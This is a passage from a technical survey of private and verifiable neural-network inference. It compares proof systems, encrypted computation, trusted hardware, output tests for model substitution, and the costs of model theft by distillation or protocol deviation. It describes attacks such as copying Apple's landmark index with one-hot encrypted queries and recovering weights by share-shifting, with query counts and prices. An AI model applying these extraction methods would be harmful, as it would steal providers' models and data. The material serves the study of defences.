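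FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. At the measured speed, a provider with 1,000 graphics processors would reach that limit in under two days. It would then need a new commitment, which 杨 reports takes about 39 minutes on one processor. The provider would also need a way to assure clients that the new commitment contains the same weights.

### What a valid proof leaves open

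A server can commit to a bad model and still give valid proofs that its answers came from that model. To address this, the server can also prove how well the committed model performs. Liu, Xie and Zhang extended zkCNN to prove a secret model's accuracy on 20 images. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) packages such proofs into certificates of benchmark results. A server could still train its model to memorise a public benchmark. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reduces this risk by letting an auditor choose the inputs after the server has committed to the weights.

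A proof also doesn't establish that the committed model is the advertised one. Anyone can check this for an open model by downloading the weights, applying the published conversion to integers, and recomputing Sable's commitment. If the model is closed, outsiders can only tell that the server keeps using the same weights, and only if it shows every client the same commitment.

That is still useful if the client trusts the developer but not the company that passes on its queries. Anthropic gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. If the developer publishes the commitment, the routing service can't produce valid proofs with a cheaper model. It is much less useful against a developer that misrepresents its own model. In Sable, such a developer could commit to weights outside the permitted range, which would break the guarantee that nothing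 wraps round. Solberg proposes a one-time proof that all the weights are in range, but has not built it.

Most importantly for private inference, the server sees the client's input in these systems. In zkLLM, the client submits its prompt to the server, and "zero-knowledge" refers only to the weights. Dong and colleagues likewise criticize earlier schemes for protecting either the model or the input but not both.

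### Proofs over ciphertexts

The client can also hide its input by sending it under homomorphic encryption. The server runs the network on the ciphertext and proves that it computed the ciphertext it returns by applying the committed weights to the one it received.

The proof also protects the client from selective failures, such as a returned ciphertext that decrypts to nonsense only for some inputs. The client checks the proof before decrypting, so whether it rejects the result depends only on data the server already has.

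Computations under homomorphic encryption are hard to prove because the encryption turns simple arithmetic into much more complicated arithmetic. A ciphertext typically consists of polynomials with thousands of coefficients, so even multiplying by one weight requires thousands of multiplications. The encryption and the proof also tend to use different moduli. To prove that 3 × 40 is 20 modulo 100 in a system with another modulus, the server has to supply the quotient, 1, prove that 3 × 40 = 1 × 100 + 20, and prove that 20 is less than 100. It has to do something similar for every coefficient. Operations that control noise, such as bootstrapping, add more work.

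*Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023), a survey, found that the first two schemes of this kind couldn't handle such noise-control operations, and judged proofs over ciphertexts too costly for realistic use. Its most promising candidate was a proof system that works directly on the encryption's polynomials. By contrast, *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) concluded that combining proofs with homomorphic encryption can be practical, but it also called for proof systems designed for encrypted computation. More recent work includes *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026), which targets CKKS, the encryption scheme that CRISP uses.

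The encrypted ResNet-20 inference described earlier took 810.70 seconds on one processor core. If proving it took 50 times as long as running it, as in Sable, the proof for one small image would take more than 11 hours. The real ratio would probably be higher, because Sable relies on small numbers that suit its prime.

It may be possible to get both privacy and verification with less overhead. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) gets weaker forms of verification by adding a few extra tokens to the computation in a protocol that already hides the client's text. *Maverick* (2026) combines privacy and verification by delegating matrix-vector products to the server.

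### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip whose memory the machine's operator can't read. The chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded, and the client checks the signature with the manufacturer's key. If the software verifies the weights before loading them, the client also learns which model is running. The client can also hide its input by encrypting it to a key that exists only inside the chip. Inference runs at close to normal speed.

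Xia and colleagues identify the assumption as trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the implementation of the protected environment. For Nvidia's H100, noze reports that the manufacturer's guarantee excludes sophisticated physical attacks. The operator the client distrusts often has the chip in its own building, so a determined operator has the best opportunity for those attacks. Still, opening up a chip to steal one customer's scan takes far more effort than sending a false message.

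### Recomputation and fingerprints

An auditor with a copy of the weights can check the server by rerunning some queries. If the server falsifies a tenth of its answers, an auditor that checks 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one false answer. The client has to assume that the auditor is honest and that the computation is reproducible. The auditor must also see the input, so checking real customers' queries would compromise their privacy. The auditor could avoid this by posing as a customer and checking only its own queries.

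Two or more servers can also check each other's results. If they disagree, a referee finds the first step at which their results differ and recomputes only that step. Xia and colleagues note that this works as long as one server is honest. However, every server needs the weights, so a company with a secret model would again have to trust outside operators.

Floating-point results vary slightly, so honest servers would fail a check that required an exact match. Solberg describes TOPLOC, a method in which the server sends a compact fingerprint of its hidden values and a verifier that has the model checks it, allowing small differences. This works only if no model that takes less compute produces a close enough fingerprint. A tolerance wide enough for rounding errors could let through a lightly compressed copy of the promised model.

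*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) removes the need for an auditor who has the weights. The server commits to all the intermediate values, then opens the ones along randomly chosen paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the client checks about 3.4 megabytes in 12.44 milliseconds. zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove an inference on the same model.

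The client has to assume that a substitute model would give noticeably different values along a random path, and a server that changes only a few values may go undetected. The opened paths also include the model's weights, so a client that collects many proofs learns more and more of the model.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) stays closer to a full proof but proves only a sample of layers, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. If a proof covered 8 of 80 layers, a server that falsified one layer would escape detection nine times in ten. The sample must also be unpredictable. If the server could derive it by hashing its own commitments, it could keep changing them slightly until the sample missed the false layer.

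### Statistical tests of outputs

A client that receives only text can still test whether that text is consistent with the promised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether a service's answers follow the advertised model's probabilities, without accusing honest providers or missing substitutions.

The main difficulty is that honest providers use different settings. One may sample more randomly than another or add its own instructions to every prompt, and both change the text. A provider may also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) relies on the fact that an honest change of settings raises or lowers the probability of all the answers together under the advertised model, while a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual at any level of randomness. It therefore examines the least probable answers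 instead of the average. Its evaluation used 143,955 responses from commercial services, including 26 honest endpoints.

These tests work only if the substitute model's output is detectably different and the provider doesn't recognise the test queries and answer them with the real model. Private inference helps with the second condition by hiding the text of the queries. The tester also needs a trustworthy copy of the advertised model, or at least its output probabilities, which is easy to get for open models and hard for closed ones. Even then, a patient can't learn from a test on many answers whether the right model processed one particular scan.

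## How likely cheating is in commercial services, and what protection is worth

Checks on clients and servers add overhead to every honest query, so their value depends on how likely either side is to cheat. Srinivasan and colleagues considered clients the bigger worry because a service has one server but many clients, who have different set-ups and incentives and can easily remain anonymous. *RobPI* adds that clients control their own machines, whereas a cloud provider restricts access to its computers and would face a public backlash if it cheated. One dishonest client is also enough to steal a model.

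### Many clients, one server

The provider's risk of model theft grows with the number of clients. If one client in 10,000 would try to steal the model, a service with 10,000 clients has a 63% chance of including at least one who would, while a service for 20 hospitals has a 0.2% chance. A patient's risk does not depend on the number of other clients, because the patient deals with one server, and a dishonest server can cheat every client.

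Whether the client is anonymous depends on the business. A service may know its client from a signed contract, as with a hospital, or may let people open accounts under false names. How much control the client has over its own machine also varies. In Live Caller ID Lookup, a service that identifies incoming phone calls, the phone's operating system sends the encrypted queries. Apple's *Understanding how Live Caller ID Lookup preserves privacy* explains that the app that registers the user never sees the phone numbers or the tokens that authorise each query. An attacker would have to tamper with the operating system or imitate it to falsify a message.

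The claim that servers are accountable is the weakest part of the argument, because a company faces consequences only if someone catches it cheating. A client of Delphi often can't distinguish a sabotaged circuit from an outage, and can't prove sabotage without exposing its own data. An employee or an intruder could also misuse a company's server without its approval.

### Cryptographic services in use

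Apple and Microsoft both offer consumer features that compute on encrypted data. The features they document look things up in a database, and none runs a secret neural network on the server.

Apple's Enhanced Visual Search, which finds landmarks in a user's photos, is the closest commercial example of private neural network inference. According to Apple, a neural network on the phone picks out a possible landmark and turns that part of the photo into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The phone encrypts the embedding and sends it to a server, which uses homomorphic encryption to compare it with an index of known landmarks and returns encrypted similarity scores. Because the network runs on the phone, the service doesn't use a protocol to hide the network's weights.

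| Service | What the server looks up | What the server should not learn | What the client should not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Enhanced Visual Search | Landmarks similar to part of a photo | The embedding, and who sent it | No promise about the index |
| Apple, exact lookups (caller ID, web filtering, logos for business email) | The entry for one phone number, web address or business | Which entry the client wanted | No promise about other entries |
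| Microsoft Edge, Password Monitor | Whether a saved login appears in a list of stolen ones | The username and password | Anything beyond the result |

Apple's lookups protect only the client's query. According to *Swift Homomorphic Encryption*, the documentation for Apple's published library, a client may learn entries it did not request, and a server with a small enough database could meet the privacy requirements by sending the whole database to every client.

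A client of the landmark search could probably copy much of the index with permitted queries. In *Wally*, the paper behind the search, Asi, Boemer and colleagues (2024) compute each similarity score by multiplying the client's embedding and a stored one number by number and adding the products. A client that sends the encrypted list (1, 0, 0, …) as its embedding therefore gets back the first number of every stored embedding in the part of the index it queries. It can get the other numbers by moving the 1 along the list in further queries.

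Microsoft tries to protect both the client and the server in its Password Monitor feature. Microsoft Research's *Password Monitor* describes how the browser first gets a hash of the login that only the server can compute, without revealing the login to the server. The browser then encrypts this hash, and the server compares it with its list of stolen logins. A client can't test millions of guesses on its own computer, because every guess needs the server's help. Microsoft says that with APSI, the library behind the feature, the client learns nothing beyond the intended result.

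The browser reveals two bytes of a hash of the username, so the server only has to search about 60,000 of some 4 billion stolen logins. Microsoft Research says its protocol is based partly on a paper about this kind of lookup "with Malicious Security", but doesn't state which deviations from the protocol the browser's version withstands.

Asi and colleagues prove their search secure against semi-honest adversaries. The library's documentation also includes advice for clients facing a malicious server. A client must not reveal anything about how a reply decrypted, including how much noise it contained, or the server could gradually recover the client's secret key. An app that automatically repeats a request after a bad reply could break this rule.

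Malicious clients could also harm other clients. The landmark search reduces the server's work by revealing which part of the index each query concerns, so clients send fake queries to hide the real ones. Each client adds only one or two fakes per real query on average, and the privacy guarantee depends on the fakes from all clients combined. If the server's operator ran thousands of simulated phones that sent no fakes, the remaining clients would have less protection than the proof establishes.

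### Trusted hardware for larger models

For larger models, Apple has relied on hardware instead. *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (Green, 2025) describes Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a system of locked-down servers that run only approved software, keep no long-term data and send each phone a hash of the software they are running. A public log of these hashes makes it hard to add new software secretly.

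The servers still process the user's data unencrypted. Green considers this a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption, because it depends on Apple getting a lot of complicated hardware and software right. He still considers it much better than ordinary servers that employees can log in to. He expected fully homomorphic encryption to remain limited for a long time to models small enough to run on a phone. Cryptographic protocols for language models take minutes per token, which supports his view that encryption is impractical for large models.

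Christoffel (2026) reports in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google Cloud* that by July 2026 Apple had started using Google's servers for some of its AI features, so users have another company to consider.

Trusted hardware also gives the client no shares to shift, though black-box extraction remains possible.

None of these documents from Apple and Microsoft reports a client or server deviating from a protocol in a live service. The Muse and SEEK experiments used the researchers' own copies of networks. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody would try, because the documented lookups have no hidden layers for a client to attack, and a server may be unable to detect a successful deviation from a semi-honest protocol.

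### What distillation shows about clients

The behavior of some customers of ordinary AI services is better evidence of motive. Lawfare reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that they had been victims of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

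The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024. The companies allegedly bought access through a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and used software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

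The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

There is also independent evidence that distillation is common in China, some of it published by the developers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model.

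Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials at a July meeting defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. The official said the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

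All of this evidence concerns queries that the services accepted and answered. It shows that some clients will spend heavily and evade identity checks to copy a model's abilities, but it doesn't show that they would falsify cryptographic messages.

They would have a reason to do so if a valuable language model ran under a semi-honest protocol, because stealing the weights would give them the model's full capabilities, which distillation can't reproduce for a leading model. A model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 hidden values per token returns at most 4,096 independent scores per query. If share-shifting works on transformers, which nobody appears to have demonstrated, it would need about 1.7 million queries to recover that model's weights, roughly a ninth of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. Computing capacity would be a bigger obstacle than accounts, since the queries would take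 45 years of continuous running at the 832 seconds per token that BumbleBee needs for a model of this size.

A company might still prefer distillation, because it needs no cryptographic expertise and is easier to defend as normal practice than possessing another company's exact weights.

Private inference would also weaken some of the defences that the agencies recommend, such as looking for suspicious prompts, which encryption hides. A provider could still watch for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, or that reach their limit as soon as they are opened. But Anthropic's figures average only about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit of 1,000 queries a day would have let the average account finish all its exchanges within a day.

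### What is known about servers

The case against servers rests more on motive and opportunity than on recorded cheating. Dong and colleagues consider a server that returns random results or uses a poor model, and note that false medical results could mislead patients. Ren and colleagues note that when a client sends encrypted data, the server does all the heavy computing although the client gets most of the benefit. They conclude that a server may lack the incentive to do the work at all. The same imbalance also gives it a reason to do less of the computation than it should.

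Providers have more temptation to cheat in ordinary services, where customers see only text, than in Delphi, where a server can't secretly run a smaller network. Resellers such as the transfer stations have an especially good opportunity to cheat because they handle every request, and a customer who breaks the developer's rules by using one can hardly complain to the developer. However, the advisory contains no accusation that they substitute models.

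An audit that finds unexpected answers can't easily establish cheating. The provider may be using a compressed copy of the model to save money, but its software may also have a bug, or it may be deliberately weakening its answers as a defence. The US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to customers they suspect of distilling their models. An honest customer who looks suspicious would then get worse answers without knowing it.

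This defence conflicts with verifiable inference. A provider that proves every answer came from one committed model can't give some customers a weaker version, because the proof would fail. The provider could refuse to serve suspicious accounts, but then their owners would know they had been identified.

### The price of stealing a model

SEEK would need about 536 million calls to copy ResNet-18 from labels alone, which would take 17 years at one second per call if the calls ran one after another. The attack that uses scores would need about 11,700 calls, or three and a quarter hours, if rounding errors allowed it to work on a network this deep. Assuming one second per call favors the attacker, since CrypTFlow2 took about ten minutes per query on the larger ResNet-50 over a long-distance connection.

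The smaller figure also depends on the network having a thousand classes. A model that sorts retinal scans into five grades of disease returns only five scores, so an attack on a network of the same size would need 200 times as many queries. The table assumes a price of 10 cents per query and compares these attacks with training an imitation on 100,000 scans labeled through permitted queries.

| Method | Calls | Time at one call per second | Price at 10 cents per call |
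|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting shares, 1,000 scores | 11,700 | 3¼ hours | $1,170 |
| Shifting shares, 5 scores | 2.34 million | 27 days | $234,000 |
| Shifting shares, label only | 536 million | 17 years | $53.6 million |
| Labelling 100,000 scans | 100,000 | 28 hours | $10,000 |

The thief could also train a substitute without using the service. Anyone can download a trained ResNet-18 for free, so the thief would not need to train that one. A retinal model, though, is valuable mainly because of its training data. If a specialist charged $5 to label each scan, 100,000 labels would cost $500,000, far more than the computing. The US agencies make a similar point about language models when they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

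On these assumptions, SEEK makes no financial sense, because it would be cheaper than buying new labels only if each query cost less than a tenth of a cent. Returning only the label is therefore a very effective protection if customers don't need scores.

If the service returns five scores, share-shifting costs less than half as much as new labels. But a thief who already has unlabelled scans can make an imitation of the model for $10,000, and checking that clients follow the protocol does not prevent that. Muse and SIMC are useful mainly against thieves who have no suitable scans or who need the exact weights.

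The cost of protection has fallen sharply. For a network with 50,000 ReLUs, Muse sends about 9.3 gigabytes more per query than unprotected garbled circuits would, and SIMC about 0.4. At an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte, the extra data costs about 47 cents per query with Muse and 2 cents with SIMC. Both also need more computing.

Protection against theft makes most sense for a valuable model that gets few queries, because the provider pays for it on every query, including honest ones, while the loss from a theft stays the same however many customers the provider has. SIMC's extra data would cost $0.02 per query, or $20,000 a year for a million queries. If a theft would cost the provider $500,000, that expense is worthwhile only if it lowers the annual chance of theft by at least 4 percentage points. With 10,000 queries a year, the data would cost $200 and the threshold would fall to 0.04 percentage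 points.

### Catching cheats some of the time

Covert security is a compromise between semi-honest and malicious security. It assumes that a party will cheat unless it is likely to be caught. In the strongest version that Aumann and Lindell defined, a party in the ideal world may ask the trusted party for permission to cheat. With probability ε, called the deterrence factor, the trusted party alerts the honest party and the cheater learns nothing. Otherwise, the cheater learns the honest party's input and can choose that party's output.

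In a protocol based on garbled circuits, the server prepares ten circuits, and the client inspects nine and evaluates the tenth. A single sabotaged circuit escapes inspection one time in ten, so the probability of detection, ε, is 0.9. The server can generate each circuit from a short random seed, so it needs to send only a fingerprint of each circuit at first, then nine seeds and one full circuit, instead of ten full circuits. The oblivious transfers need similar protection.

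Cheating pays only if

(1 − ε) × gain > ε × penalty.

With ε at 0.9, a penalty larger than a ninth of the gain is enough to deter a rational cheat.

The same approach could work against clients of Delphi. A client can usefully deviate only in the preprocessing phase, which doesn't involve its real input. The server could make the client commit to a random seed before each preprocessing run and derive all its random choices from it. After some runs, selected at random, the client would reveal the seed. The server would recompute every message the client should have sent, compare them with the real ones and throw the run away. An honest client would lose nothing private. This design would need a security proof, but the arithmetic is promising, because extraction takes so many dishonest queries:

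| Share of runs inspected | Extra preprocessing | Chance that 100 dishonest queries escape | Chance that 11,700 escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% | 1 in 120,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 37% | practically zero |
| 10% | 11% | 1 in 38,000 | practically zero |

At the lowest rate, the server would catch the thief after about 1,000 queries on average. If each query returns a thousand scores, the thief could have up to 9% of ResNet-18's weights by then. The server should also refuse a client's further queries until it gets the seed, so that the client can't avoid inspection by disconnecting.

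Detecting a thief does little good if the thief can open another account. A thief with 11,700 accounts could send one query from each and lose about 12 of them. To stop this, the server would have to treat the first failed inspection as an attack on the whole service, and could then switch every client to a protocol such as SIMC. There should be few false alarms, because honest clients with working software never fail an inspection.

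Covert protocols can also require the parties to sign their messages. If an inspection fails, the honest party then has evidence of cheating that it can show to others. Preprocessing uses no private input, such as a medical scan, so publishing this evidence wouldn't expose the client's data.

### When contracts and limits are enough

A contract is most useful when the provider knows its clients, can take them to court and has some way to detect cheating. A group of 20 hospitals meets the first two conditions, and random inspections could meet the third. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms ban distillation, but such terms achieve little when clients hide behind resellers or work in another country.

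A service can check users' identities and limit their queries while keeping the queries anonymous. In Live Caller ID Lookup, the service authenticates each user once, and the phone then obtains tokens for anonymous queries. A provider could limit each user by issuing a fixed number of tokens per day. But if a query turned out to be malicious, the provider couldn't tell whose token had been used, so it couldn't ban the user.

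A provider can also monitor its total traffic, since encryption hides the content of queries but not their number. In a service that handles a million queries a month, SEEK's 536 million calls would be obvious even if the thief spread them over thousands of accounts. A score-based attack's 11,700 calls would add just over 1% to a month's traffic. A label-only service with a known set of customers can therefore reasonably rely on contracts and limits to protect its weights, while an open service that returns a thousand scores needs checks inside the protocol.
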